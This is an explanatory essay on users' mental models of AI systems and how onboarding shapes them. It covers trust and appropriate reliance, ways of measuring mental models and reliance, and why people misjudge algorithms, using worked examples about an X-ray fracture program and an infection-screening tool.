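# Human-AI Onboarding and Users' Mental Models of AI Systems

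## What is a mental model of an AI system, and when is it appropriate?

A mental model of an AI system is a person's idea of what the system does, how it works and where it fails. People use it to explain and predict the system's behavior and to decide how to act with it. For example, a doctor in an emergency department might read X-rays of injured wrists with the help of a program that labels each image "fracture" or "no fracture", though she makes the final call. Whether she accepts a label or relies on her own reading depends on what she believes about the program, for instance that it rarely misses a hairline crack or that it mislabels old injuries. These beliefs come from using the program, from colleagues, and from the half-hour introduction she attended when it arrived.

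That half-hour was a form of onboarding, which is the information, examples and practice that introduce a person to an AI system before or during first use. Onboarding can be as brief as a product's name or as long as a training course. Here, its purpose was to give the doctor a usable mental model before she could form one from her own experience.

### Trust, reliance, misuse and disuse

*Trust in automation*, Lee and See's 2004 review of research on systems such as autopilots, ship navigation and factory control, distinguishes trusting a machine from relying on it. Trust is an attitude, the expectation that a machine or another person will help someone reach her goals when the outcome is uncertain and she stands to lose by it. Reliance is a behaviour, which for an AI adviser means acting on its output. Lee and See drew on the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, who held that beliefs shape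 attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour as far as circumstances allow. A user's mental model is among the beliefs at the start of this sequence. Because circumstances also affect behaviour, a doctor may fully trust an AI program for reading images and still not use it on a busy night, when opening it takes longer than reading the image herself.

Lee and See describe inappropriate reliance with two terms from Parasuraman and Riley (1997), misuse and disuse. Misuse is relying on automation when one should not, and it implies no bad intent. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* misused a faulty navigation system when they let it carry them off course for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. Disuse is ignoring or rejecting automation that would have helped, as some paper-mill operators did with automated controllers. Automation bias is the tendency to follow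 an automated suggestion despite contrary evidence, or to miss what the automation fails to flag, and it leads towards misuse. Algorithm aversion, which leads towards disuse, is the tendency to prefer a human judge to an algorithm that performs at least as well, especially after seeing the algorithm err.

### Two origins of the concept

The psychologist Kenneth Craik's *The Nature of Explanation* (1943) was the first work to use the term "mental model" explicitly, according to Schulz's *From Mental Models to Algorithmic Imaginaries to Co-Constructive Mental Models*. Craik held that people predict events using a small-scale model of the world, whose parts relate to each other in ways similar to the parts of the real thing. Philip Johnson-Laird developed this into a theory of reasoning in *Mental Models* (1983). According to *AI Mental Models* (2026), this tradition holds that people reason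 by building and revising models of possible situations, not only by applying formal rules. For example, someone who hears that the fork is left of the plate, and the plate is left of the knife, can picture the row and see that the fork is left of the knife. If she hears instead that the fork and the knife are both left of the plate, two orders are possible, so she can't conclude whether the fork or the knife is further left. If she stops at the first row she pictures, she will wrongly take that order as the only one.

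Donald Norman studied mental models through the devices people use. His chapter, *Some Observations on Mental Models*, opened another 1983 book titled *Mental Models*, edited by Dedre Gentner and Albert Stevens. Brewer, in *Models in Science and Mental Models in Scientists and Nonscientists*, traced one of at least two current meanings of the term in cognitive psychology to that book. Norman distinguished among the target system (the device itself), the conceptual model (an accurate and complete account devised by designers or teachers), and the mental model (what the user actually has in mind). He thought that users' models are incomplete and hard to run mentally, that they decay when people stop using a device, and that people confuse similar devices with one another.

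Norman's evidence was informal. He asked people to think aloud while they solved arithmetic problems on hand-held calculators, and they pressed CLEAR several times before each problem, whichever calculator they used. The simple four-function calculator needed two presses to empty all its registers, but the more advanced ones did not need clearing between problems. The habit was wrong as a description of the advanced machines, but it produced right answers on any calculator and saved people from having to remember which was which. Norman wrote that a user's model need not be technically accurate, and usually is not, but it must be functional. The same vagueness also led to a minor case of disuse, in which one user wrote partial results on paper because she was afraid of wiping the calculator's memory by mistake.

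Designers cannot put a conceptual model directly into a user's head. The Interaction Design Foundation's *Mental models* explains that designers and users are connected only through what Norman later called the "system image", which is the design as the user encounters and interprets it. A program that prints one word under an X-ray gives users very little to interpret, so what the hospital adds in onboarding matters more.

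### Functional and structural models

A functional model, the kind Norman's calculator users had, is knowledge of how to use a system and what it will do. A structural model is knowledge of how the system works inside. *Exploring Human-AI Collaboration Using Mental Models of Early Adopters* (2025) treats mental models as functional, covering how to use an AI tool, when to use it, and what it can do. Suppose the program's labels are much less accurate for children than for adults. A doctor who has noticed this has a useful piece of a functional model. If she also knows that the labels are less accurate because the training images came mostly from adults and the growth plates in a child's bones can look like breaks, she has a piece of a structural model.

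Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, cite studies going back to the 1980s in which structural knowledge, an understanding of a system's inner mechanisms, improved performance, learning and the transfer of skills. They also give the example of a coding agent, an AI system that reads and edits a programmer's files on her behalf. The programmer may believe that the agent cannot read any file on her "gitignore" list, which tells version-control software what to leave out. If she is wrong, she may send sensitive data to an outside company, and the agent's answers may not reveal the mistake. Watching what a system does teaches users little about failures that leave no visible trace, or about conditions that have not come up yet.

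Lee and See give a partly parallel account of the basis of trust. People can trust automation for its performance (its record so far), its process (how it operates) or its purpose (why its designers built it). Drawing on research about trust between people, they suggested that trust tends to be stable when it rests on several of these and fragile when it rests on only one. So a doctor who knows only the program's track record can choose well today but may struggle to do so when the hospital changes its scanner.

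### Why an appropriate model need not be complete

Appropriate reliance means accepting an AI system's output when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. A mental model is appropriate to the extent that it helps users do this. Its most important part is the user's understanding of the error boundary, which separates the cases the system gets right from those it gets wrong.

An invented example with 100 X-rays shows how much a doctor's mental model of an AI program can affect accuracy. Sixty of the X-rays are of adults (type A) and 40 are of children (type B). The program is right on 57 of the adult X-rays and 20 of the children's. The doctor, reading alone, is right on 75% of each type, or 45 adults and 30 children. Four simple rules for when to follow the program give four different results.

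| The doctor's rule | Correct, type A (60) | Correct, type B (40) | Correct in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always accept the program's label | 57 | 20 | 77 |
| Never accept it | 45 | 30 | 75 |
| Accept it only for type A | 57 | 30 | 87 |
| Accept it only for type B | 45 | 20 | 65 |

The program is the same in all four rows. If the doctor follows it everywhere, she gets two more answers right than she would alone. If she also knows one fact about where it fails, she gets another ten right. If she believes the reverse of that fact, she gets ten fewer right than she would with no program, so a bad mental model can make a helpful program harmful. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) makes the general point that a human-AI team's performance depends on both the AI's overall accuracy and the person's ability to detect errors and understand how the system behaves.

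The doctor needs very little knowledge to reach 87. Even if she wrongly thinks the program fails on children because their images are smaller, she will still override it in the right cases, much as Norman's users got right answers by pressing CLEAR too often. Her mistake would matter only when the false reason and the true one led to different decisions, as with a small adult or a large image of a child's wrist.

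Getting 87 cases right is not perfect reliance either. Under the rule, the doctor accepts the program's three errors on adults, and she sometimes replaces a correct label on a child's image with her own wrong reading. If her errors and the program's are independent, at least one of them is right in about 94 of the 100 cases, so someone who could always tell which one to believe would get about seven more right. That would require clues about individual images, and the rule only distinguishes adults from children.

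The overall accuracy of 77% also depends on the mix of patients. In a children's hospital, the same program would be right half the time, so a doctor who knew only the overall figure would overestimate the program's accuracy on her own ward.

### Lee and See's tests of trust

Lee and See proposed three ways to check whether trust matches what automation can do, and each reveals a different fault in the doctor's trust.

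Calibration is how closely a user's trust in a system matches its capability. Too much trust, or overtrust, can lead to misuse, while too little, or distrust, can lead to disuse. A doctor who expects the program to be right about 77 times in 100 is well calibrated to it as a whole. But she would reasonably follow it in every case, and so miss the ten correct answers that the better rule would have given her.

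Resolution is how precisely a user's trust reflects differences in a system's capability. The program's accuracy drops from 95% on adults to 50% on children. If the doctor's confidence drops only from "very good" to "fairly good", her trust has changed much less than the program's capability, and she will probably keep accepting its labels for children, which are no better than a coin toss.

Specificity is how closely trust attaches to a particular part or moment. Functional specificity means having separate levels of trust for separate functions or modes instead of one level for the whole machine, and the idea can be extended to types of case. Temporal specificity means that trust changes when the system's capability changes, for instance after a software update. With low temporal specificity, the doctor would still judge the updated program by how the old version behaved.

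The 2004 review mostly considered machines with fixed functions that an operator switched on or off, though Lee and See acknowledged that real reliance is often a matter of degree. *Trusting Automation* (Chiou and Lee, 2023) revisited the subject for increasingly capable automation. The three tests apply well enough to AI advisers, but specificity is harder to achieve when a system has no labelled modes and users have to discover the types of case themselves.

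### Three models that a decision-maker needs

So far the doctor's mental model has been a model of the program. Holstein and Satzger (2025), in *Development of Mental Models in Human-AI Collaboration*, argue that this is only part of what a decision-maker needs. Older decision-support systems ran on explicit rules that codified what experts in the field already believed, so their logic fitted the user's existing ideas. Neural networks offer no such fit, and Holstein and Satzger therefore separate three mental models:

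- The domain model covers the subject matter itself, including what the data stand for in the world and which patterns are meaningful.
- The information-processing model covers how the AI system turns inputs into recommendations, and when those are reliable.
- The complementarity-awareness model covers how the person's own strengths and weaknesses compare with the system's.

Their example is an engineer who monitors a factory process with an AI system that flags anomalies. When the system raises an alert, she understands that it reacted to a sudden fall in temperature followed by a slow rise (information processing). She recognizes the pattern as someone opening the windows in winter, which does not affect quality in this plant (domain). She judges that she knows better than the system in this case and overrides it (complementarity awareness).

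To decide when to rely on an AI system, users need to know where they themselves fail as well as where the system does. In the X-ray example, suppose a colleague who specializes in adult wrists gets 59 of the 60 adult images right alone, and the usual 30 of the 40 children's. If she accepts the program's labels for adults, she scores 87, like the first doctor. If she ignores the program, she scores 89. The program and its error boundary are the same, but she does better without it, so never accepting its labels would not count as disuse for her. Holstein and Satzger note that people are poor judges of where they themselves fail without outside feedback.

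Holstein and Satzger pair each model with something that might develop it: context about the data for the domain model, transparency about the system's reasoning for the information-processing model, and feedback on performance for complementarity awareness. They derived these pairings from existing theory and did not test them, leaving that to later experiments. They also warn that each remedy can backfire, for example when an oversimplified explanation gives a person a distorted picture of the system. The distinction among the three models is useful even without these propositions, because it shows what a course that only describes the AI would leave out.

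### Is the concept too loose?

Some researchers who study mental models of AI are unhappy with the term. In a workshop proposal on the problem, Sanchez, Yun and colleagues complain that researchers took the concept from cognitive psychology and often apply it by intuition. They see it used interchangeably with folk theories, which are users' informal explanations of how a system works, and with sensemaking, the continuing effort to work out what is going on. Researchers also elicit mental models with methods such as interviews, drawings and prediction tests, and each method rests on its own assumption about what a mental model is. Sanchez, Vereschak and Deroy (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, an earlier review of 88 studies. They found that the type of system and the habits of each research community influenced the choice of method more than theory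 did. They also found that the functional-structural distinction does not cover everything, because some studies treat users' models as analogies, or as pictures of the AI as a kind of person.

Schulz's objection is more political. In his reading, Norman's scheme leaves developers to decide both what the system is and what its users think of it. As a counterweight, he uses media scholar Taina Bucher's concept of the "algorithmic imaginary", which covers what people think algorithms are and should be, and what those ideas make possible. His objection seems a little unfair to Norman, who insisted that the only way to learn what models users have is to observe the users. But the worry is reasonable when researchers score a user's model by how closely it resembles the designer's.

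There is still a good case for keeping the concept. A folk theory is an explanation that may or may not affect what anyone does, and sensemaking is a process. A mental model is what a person holds at a given time and can use to make predictions, which can then be checked. These checks matter more with newer systems. Saßmannshausen and Wagener (2026), in *Rethink Your Mental Model in the Age of Generative AI*, argue that ideas people carry over from deterministic machines and human teamwork systematically misdescribe large language models, the text-predicting models that underlie current chatbots and agents. Judging a mental model by the choices it supports also answers part of Schulz's complaint, because the standard is then the system's record on real cases. For example, the doctor's rule about children's wrists can be tested on the X-rays, whether or not the program's designers would have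 described the program that way.

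## How can a user's mental model be measured?

Researchers cannot see a mental model, so they infer it from what people say, draw, predict or do, which they call elicitation. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues sort the methods into four families: answers to a researcher's questions, participant-led explanations, structured judgments such as rating scales and prediction tests, and objects the participant makes, such as drawings. Researchers can also use behaviour during use as evidence. These methods rest on different assumptions, so two of them can give different accounts of the same person's mental model.

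Different methods may give very different results for the same user's mental model. Suppose a research team tries every method in the same week on the doctor who reads wrist X-rays with an AI program. Her program is right on 95% of adults' images and 50% of children's.

### Asking, drawing and testing

In an interview, the doctor says that the program is weaker on children because it learned mostly from adults, and that she checks those labels carefully. The review *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019) describes structured interviews and questions asked during another task as usual ways to study mental models. Interviews assume that people can put their model into words and that they act on the model they describe. The second assumption often fails. *Relational Dissonance in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) found that people often described their relationship to conversational agents differently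 from how they dealt with them.

The team then asks her to think aloud while she reads ten X-rays. She talks about bone edges and swelling but never mentions a patient's age. Thinking aloud shows what people attend to as they work, provided they are conscious of their reasoning and can voice it as they go. Her silence about age is hard to interpret, because she may have forgotten the program's weakness or may allow for it out of habit.

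In a teach-back, the user explains the program to a researcher who plays a new colleague. She says it compares each image with a stored library of old fractures. The program has no such library, so this part of her structural model is wrong. Teaching forces people to connect what they know, which exposes gaps, but it may also push them to invent a mechanism they had never thought about.

Asking users to draw a system can reveal beliefs that an interviewer would not think to ask about. For example, a user might draw an arrow from her own corrections back into a program because she wrongly believes that it learns whenever she overrides it. Lee and Lee (2022) used drawings to study how people picture the surroundings of voice assistants such as Alexa. The method suits people who think about a system as parts and connections, and *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018) cites evidence that many people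 use mental imagery to reason about complex systems. But researchers still have to work out what each arrow means, usually by asking the person who drew it.

On a comprehension scale, a doctor might rate her understanding of an AI program six out of seven. Such ratings are quick to collect and easy to compare across hundreds of people, but they depend on how well each person can judge their own understanding, and people tend to overestimate it.

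A prediction test avoids that problem because researchers can check the answers. The team shows the doctor new X-rays and asks which label the program will give. But she can score well without understanding the program. She is right on 75% of images when she reads alone, so if her errors and the program's are independent, she could give her own diagnosis every time and still match the program's label on nearly three-quarters of adults' images. Her score is evidence that she understands the program only if it beats that baseline.

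Asking her to predict whether the program will be right on each image reveals more. She expects it to be right on nine of ten adults' images and eight of ten children's, but it is actually right on only five of ten children's. She knows the program is less accurate on children's images, as she said in the interview, but she badly underestimates the difference.

Finally, the team looks at the hospital's records, which show that she accepts labels for children almost as often as labels for adults. *Understanding Mental Models of AI through Player-AI Interaction* (2021) argues for using this kind of evidence in games, where players' moves can add to what they consciously report. But to infer a mental model from moves, researchers must assume that the player's beliefs produced those moves.

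A team that only interviewed the doctor would conclude that she understands the error boundary well, while a team that only read the records would conclude that she doesn't understand it at all. They could both have done their work properly, because she remembers a fact from her introduction to the program but doesn't use it much on a busy shift. The prediction test and the records are better evidence of whether the hospital's onboarding changed decisions. The teach-back and the drawing are more useful for finding what to correct, since they revealed two false beliefs.

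However, *Metrics for Explainable AI* concluded that different methods can converge, citing work from 2001 and 2003. That evidence predates current AI systems and shows only that agreement is possible. *How to Answer Why* (Schrills and Franke, 2020) still treated the valid measurement of users' mental models as a key question for human-centred AI research.

Mental models are difficult to measure partly because researchers want to learn different things. *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, Sanchez, Vereschak and Deroy's review of 88 elicitation studies, found that some studies evaluate people's understanding of one particular system, while others probe lay theories about a whole class of systems. The doctor could have sensible views about medical AI in general and still be wrong about the program she uses. System type and research habits influenced the choice of method most clearly in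 studies of predictive and explainable AI and of self-driving or driver-assist vehicles, so a difference between drivers' models and doctors' models may come partly from the methods researchers used. The review offers nine guidelines for choosing methods more deliberately.

The timing of the measurement also matters. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* distinguishes the mental models people have before using an AI system, which rest mostly on prior beliefs, from those they have afterwards. A team that first measures the doctor's mental model months after her introduction to the system cannot tell which of her ideas came from that introduction.

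### Two measures of appropriate reliance

When an AI system gives advice and a person makes the decision, researchers can measure reliance case by case. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) proposes two measures of this reliance. In each case, the person answers alone, sees the advice, and then gives a final answer.

- **Relative AI reliance** is the share of cases with a wrong first answer and correct AI advice in which the person switches to the correct answer.
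- **Relative self-reliance** is the share of cases with a correct first answer and wrong AI advice in which the person stays with the correct answer.

Suppose that the doctor reads a new batch of 100 X-rays in this way, with fewer children among the patients than before.

| First answer | AI advice | Cases | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 65 | 65 |
| Wrong | Correct | 20 | 14 |
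| Correct | Wrong | 10 | 4 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 5 | 0 |

She switches to the program's answer in 14 of the 20 cases where her first answer was wrong and the program's was right, so her relative AI reliance is 70%. She keeps her own answer in only 4 of the 10 cases where she was right and the program was wrong, so her relative self-reliance is 40%. This is over-reliance, because in the other six cases she gave up a correct answer for a wrong one.

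Her overall accuracy does not show this. It improves from 75 correct first answers to 83 correct final ones, though the program alone would have scored 85. Her rate of agreement with the program is even less informative. Her final answer matches the program's label in 90 cases, but in 70 of them she had given the same answer before she saw the label. Schemmer and colleagues leave out those 70 cases because nobody can tell from them whether she relied on the program.

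Researchers have not settled on one way to measure appropriate reliance, so two experiments that report it can be measuring different things. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured it objectively. Ten used Schemmer and colleagues' approach, and ten used an older one that checks only whether people ended up following correct advice and rejecting wrong advice, whatever they thought at first. The remaining two measured whether the AI's influence on people's decisions was beneficial or harmful.

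Reporting both of Schemmer and colleagues' measures, relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance, is useful because a design change can improve one and worsen the other. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) compared explanations that show examples with explanations that point to features of the case. Relative AI reliance was 0.3% to 32.9% higher with examples than with features alone. Relative self-reliance was 1.0% to 24.6% lower with examples than with no explanation. These intervals are wide, so the size of either effect is uncertain, but the examples seem to have made people more willing to follow advice whether or not it was correct.

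A single combined score can also hide whether people can tell correct advice from wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations in ordinary language raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%), and the paper warns against concluding that explanations improved people's ability to make this distinction.

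Both measures also need more cases than a short experiment may supply. The doctor read 100 X-rays, but only ten counted towards her relative self-reliance. She succeeded on four of those ten, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 12% to 74%. Her score is a reason to look further, but a poor basis for judging her individually.

### Why reliance does not reveal belief

Several different beliefs could produce the doctor's scores. She may think the program is almost always right. She may know its weaknesses but doubt her own reading of children's bones. Or she may trust neither the program nor herself, and follow the label because she expects trouble if she overrides it and is wrong. Each belief would need a different remedy, and teaching her where the program fails would help only with the first.

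The scores do not even show that she had reasons for telling one case from another. She would have gotten nearly the same scores if she had rolled a die whenever she and the program disagreed, and followed the program on any number from one to four. On average, she would have switched in about 13 of the 20 cases and stayed in about 3 of the 10.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) argues that the usual definition of appropriate reliance has no formal statistical basis and can lead to contradictions. It instead defines reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI's recommendation. It treats this as separate from whether she can tell situations apart and whether her beliefs about them are accurate. The framework then compares people's results with those of an ideally rational decision-maker facing the same task, to distinguish losses caused by relying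 too much or too little from those caused by failing to tell the situations apart.

The doctor's 30 disagreements with the program show why the separation matters. The program was right in 20 and she was right in 10. If she couldn't tell these cases apart, her best policy would be to follow the program every time, which would give her 20 correct answers instead of 18. But her relative self-reliance would fall to zero, and she would seem to rely on the program far too much. Telling her to trust it less in general would probably make her less accurate. She needs a better mental model of when to trust it.

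People's reports of how much they rely on an AI system only partly match their behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' answers to a questionnaire on trust and intentions correlated moderately with how often they followed the AI's advice (r = 0.425), accounting for about 18% of the variation. People who used the AI's explanations more tended to report higher reliance, while those who used the underlying evidence more tended to report lower reliance. Measuring only how often participants agreed with the AI would not have shown how they reached their decisions.

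### Who takes part, and for how long

Most of this evidence comes from people unlike the doctor. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were lay users or crowd workers, who do short tasks online for pay. The experiments averaged about 309 participants, so small samples were not usually the problem. But 45% of the experiments used tasks that did not match the participants' expertise, and seven simulated the AI instead of building one. A crowd worker who has just met an unfamiliar task has little knowledge with which to judge the AI's advice and little to lose by accepting it. We may therefore be able to infer almost nothing about a specialist's relative self-reliance from hers.

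The experiments also tend to treat reliance as fixed. Raees and Papangelis note that researchers have rarely studied how it develops over time, and the gap extends well beyond their sample. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomized trials of algorithmic assistance, 149 of them in medicine. Only 51, or 18.6%, dealt with the possibility that people's behaviour changes as they use the algorithm. They propose that trials estimate four effects at any given point in time:

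- The *global effect* compares people who have always had the algorithm with people who have never had it.
- The *immediate effect* compares people who are using it for the first time with people who have never had it.
- The *habituation effect* compares people who have always had it with people who are using it for the first time.
- The *skilling effect* compares people who have just lost it after regular use with people who have never had it.

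In the tenth week of a hypothetical hospital trial, doctors who have never had the program read 75% of X-rays correctly. Those who receive it that week read 83% correctly, those who have had it from the start 79%, and those who have just lost it after nine weeks 71%. A conventional trial might measure only the global effect, a gain of four percentage points. But the immediate effect is a gain of eight points and the habituation effect is a loss of four, so half of the initial benefit has gone. The skilling effect is also a loss of four points, which suggests that the doctors' own reading has deteriorated.

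Wang and Baiocchi designed a trial they call a stepped double wedge to estimate all four. They randomly assign some doctors to have the program throughout and others never to have it. A third group gets the program at staggered times, and a fourth starts with it and loses it at staggered times. Each week, researchers can then compare new users, habitual users, former users and people who have never used it.

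A common and cheaper design randomizes, X-ray by X-ray, whether the doctor sees the program's label. Its weakness is that her unassisted readings come after assisted ones. If using the program has made her worse at reading alone, the gap between her assisted and unassisted readings will widen, and the program will look more helpful than it is. Wang and Baiocchi showed that this design gives biased estimates when people grow more inclined to follow the algorithm, tire of its alerts, or gradually learn how far to rely on it. Assigning each doctor to one condition throughout the trial can estimate the global effect more efficiently than the double wedge, but it is poorly suited to estimating the other three effects.

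The double wedge removes bias but gives noisier estimates. It also assumes that the algorithm stays the same throughout the trial and gives a single recommendation each time. Many generative systems meet neither condition, although Wang and Baiocchi think the same concepts apply to them. The four effects also describe results rather than their causes, so a loss from habituation could mean that doctors had come to overestimate the program or only that they had stopped looking closely. A trial could help separate these explanations by giving a short prediction test at each stage, ideally to only some of the doctors, since the test itself might teach them where the program fails.

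## Why do people find prediction and decision algorithms hard to understand?

People often have a wrong mental model of an algorithm, partly because they can't see inside it. Even a good algorithm makes errors at a fairly steady rate, and people find such rates hard to reason about. People also tend to overestimate how much they understand, and they fill the gaps with ideas from dealing with other people. Some algorithms are harder to learn than others because their errors follow no pattern that a user could easily notice.

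### Opacity

In *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), Jenna Burrell gave three reasons why people may be unable to see how an algorithm reaches its results. Its owner may keep it secret, people may lack the technical knowledge to follow it, or it may have learned a model too large and too unlike human reasoning for anyone to follow.

The reason for secrecy is often commercial. The company that sells the program for reading wrist X-rays may not want competitors to copy it. Secrecy can also be a defence, since a bank that published its rules for spotting fraud would help fraudsters avoid detection.

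Even if the company published everything, the doctor who uses the program would learn little because she can't read code. A course in programming and statistics would help only partly, because even the engineers who built the program, and can read every line of it, can't give a short reason why it labelled a particular image "fracture". They wrote the instructions for training, but the training process set the millions of numbers that produce each label, and no single number represents a crack or a growth plate. Burrell attributed this difficulty to a mismatch between mathematical optimization over very many variables and the scale at which people reason.

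A hospital that asks for the source code is therefore mistaking a problem of scale for one of secrecy. The program's scale mainly prevents users from forming a structural model of it. The doctor could still learn from a table of results that the program is right on only half of children's images. A company that hides its program's accuracy by age group harms her decisions more than one that hides its code.

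Many people don't notice that they are using an algorithm. *I Don't Know, Is AI Also Used in Airbags?* (Alizadeh, Stevens and Esau, 2021) cites a survey of 5,000 consumers by the software company Pegasystems, in which 34% said they had used AI although 84% had. The 84% figure depends on what the company counted as AI. In a 2020 survey of 3,804 people, 90% knew that voice assistants use AI, but almost a third did not think that social media did. The algorithm that ranks posts may be harder to notice because users see only a list of posts, whereas a voice assistant answers them aloud.

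### Reasoning about error rates

Even a user who knows exactly how often a tool is wrong can misunderstand what its output means. Suppose a hospital uses a tool to screen 1,000 patients for an infection that 50 of them have. The tool correctly flags 40 of the 50 and wrongly flags 95 of the others, so only 40 of the 135 flagged patients have the infection.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
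| Has the infection | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Does not have it | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

The tool is right about 895 patients, so it is 89.5% accurate. But only 40 of its 135 alerts are correct, so about 70% are false. A nurse who hears that the tool is "almost 90% accurate" may expect nearly nine in ten alerts to be correct, confusing the chance that the tool is right about any patient with the chance that it is right about a patient it has flagged. The two differ because healthy patients outnumber infected ones by 19 to 1, so the 10% of healthy patients the tool flags outnumber the 80% of infected patients it flags.

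After several false alerts in a row, she may make the opposite mistake and decide that the tool is useless. But flagged patients have about a 30% chance of infection, compared with 5% for all patients and about 1% for those not flagged. If a second test is cheap and the infection is dangerous, she should probably test all 135 flagged patients.

Overall accuracy doesn't show how many infections a tool catches or how many of its alerts are false. If 5% of patients had the infection, a tool that never flagged anyone would be 95% accurate but would find no infections. The reliability of an alert also depends on how common the infection is. On a ward where 300 of 1,000 patients have it, the tool described earlier would catch 240 of them and wrongly flag 70 other patients. Its accuracy would fall to 87%, but only about 23% of its alerts would be false.

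Physicians have trouble reasoning about probabilities despite their medical training. Surveys have found that physicians who read the same case description give very different probabilities of disease. Even when they know how common the disease is, they often fail to combine that figure correctly with a test result.

### Accepting error to reduce it

Another difficulty is that trying to avoid every error can produce more of them, yet it seems wrong to follow a rule that is certain to fail in some cases. In experiments on probability learning, people guess which of two lights will come on next. Suppose the red light comes on 70% of the time and the green 30%, in random order. Someone who always guesses red will miss every green flash but be right 70% of the time. Someone who tries to catch the green flashes as well, and guesses red 70% of the time and green 30%, will be right only 58% of the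 time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3).

The psychologist Hillel Einhorn used this research in 1986 to contrast clinical judgment, which looks for the cause of each outcome, with statistical prediction, which makes fewer errors because it accepts that some will happen. The doctor was in the same position when she disagreed with the wrist program, since she would have been right more often by always following it than by choosing case by case.

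According to *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Einhorn also proposed that people resist algorithms because they believe algorithms are bound to err but humans are capable of perfection. A rule that gets 30% of cases wrong then looks worse than a person who might get every case right, even if no one ever does.

People resist algorithms most when they look at one case at a time. *The Actuary's Final Word* (Recht, 2025) discusses the psychologist Paul Meehl, whose 1954 book compared clinical with statistical prediction. Meehl explored the boundary between treating every case as unique and treating every case as a statistic. A doctor making a decision about a particular child cannot tell from an error rate whether the prediction for that child is wrong.

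A doctor is sometimes right to treat a case as unique. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) note that she may know things that are missing from a patient's electronic record, such as whether he takes his medicine. If the algorithm uses only the record, such knowledge gives her a good reason to depart from its advice. A feeling that this patient is different is a much weaker reason, because she could have that feeling about any patient.

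People may also care less about average error than statisticians do. In nine studies with 4,820 participants, *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains* (Dietvorst and Bharti, 2020) found that people chose between forecasting methods by how likely each one seemed to give a near-perfect answer. People were less willing to use even the best possible algorithm when outcomes were harder to predict. Dietvorst and Bharti explain this by diminishing sensitivity to error, meaning that each additional unit of error bothers people less than the one before.

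For example, suppose one method of forecasting how long patients will stay in hospital is exactly right half the time and eight days out the other half. Another method is always three days out. The first has an average error of four days and the second three, so a statistician who minimizes average error would choose the second. But suppose a hospital manager's displeasure grows with the square root of the error. Her average displeasure is then about 1.41 (half of √8) with the first method and 1.73 (√3) with the second, so she would prefer the first.

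*Understanding People's Preferences for Predictions* (Dietvorst, 2025) reports 16 further studies in which people behaved consistently with this account. When people made their own predictions, they tended to give the most likely outcome rather than the average of the possible outcomes. Their preferences about error also influenced their decisions when money was at stake.

Such a preference can be reasonable. A near miss is worthless to someone guessing a password, so they should want the best chance of being exactly right. But the manager has to find beds, and an error of eight days will probably cause her more trouble than an error of three. If she chose the first method because large errors all feel alike to her, showing her their consequences would probably help more than explaining average error.

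### The illusion of understanding

People are also poor judges of how well they understand a mechanism. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure, in which participants first rated on a seven-point scale how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a zipper or a can opener. They then wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of four items, answered a question that required knowing how each one worked, read an expert's explanation and rated their understanding again.

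Participants rated their understanding of the items higher before they tried to explain them than afterwards. They overestimated their knowledge of causal mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta, so general overconfidence does not fully explain this illusion of understanding.

One possible cause is that people mistake a functional model for a structural one. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone pairing a phone with a wireless speaker who asks, "How does this work?" She wants to know what to press and has no interest in radio waves. If she later rates how well she understands the speaker, she may be answering the easier question of whether she can use it. A doctor who has used the wrist program every day for a year could make the same mistake.

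The illusion also affects how people compare algorithms with human experts. Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge (2021), in *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, asked people how well they understood how a doctor or an algorithm examines skin scans for cancer. Participants then tried to explain the process and rated their understanding again. On a seven-point scale, the average rating fell from 5.08 to 4.52 for the doctor and from 3.99 to 3.83 for the algorithm.

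Before people tried to explain the decisions, they thought they understood the doctor better than the algorithm by about 1.1 points. After they tried, the gap fell to about 0.7. Part of the apparent difference in understanding was therefore an illusion, but most of it remained. People may really know a little more about what doctors look for, or one attempt at explaining may not have been enough to correct their impression.

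People's sense of understanding an algorithm influenced their willingness to use it. In two further experiments, Cadario and colleagues showed some participants a short visual explanation of how the doctor or the algorithm reached a diagnosis. Without the explanation, people were less willing to use the algorithm than the doctor, by 0.57 points in one experiment and 1.08 in the other. The explanation reduced these gaps to 0.01 and 0.58. The researchers also ran two versions of a search advertisement for a skin-cancer app, and the advertisements appeared 14,013 times in total. About 6.4% of viewers clicked on the version that mentioned comparing a mole's shape, size and colour with those of cancerous moles, compared with 3.3% for the version without that detail.

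These results show that a brief explanation can make people more willing to try an algorithm, but not that it gave them an accurate mental model. One of the pictures showed the algorithm comparing a mole with libraries of benign and cancerous moles. Many image classifiers keep no such library after training, though the doctor in the wrist example wrongly believed that her program did. Such a picture can make people more willing to use a program without helping them tell its good answers from its bad ones.

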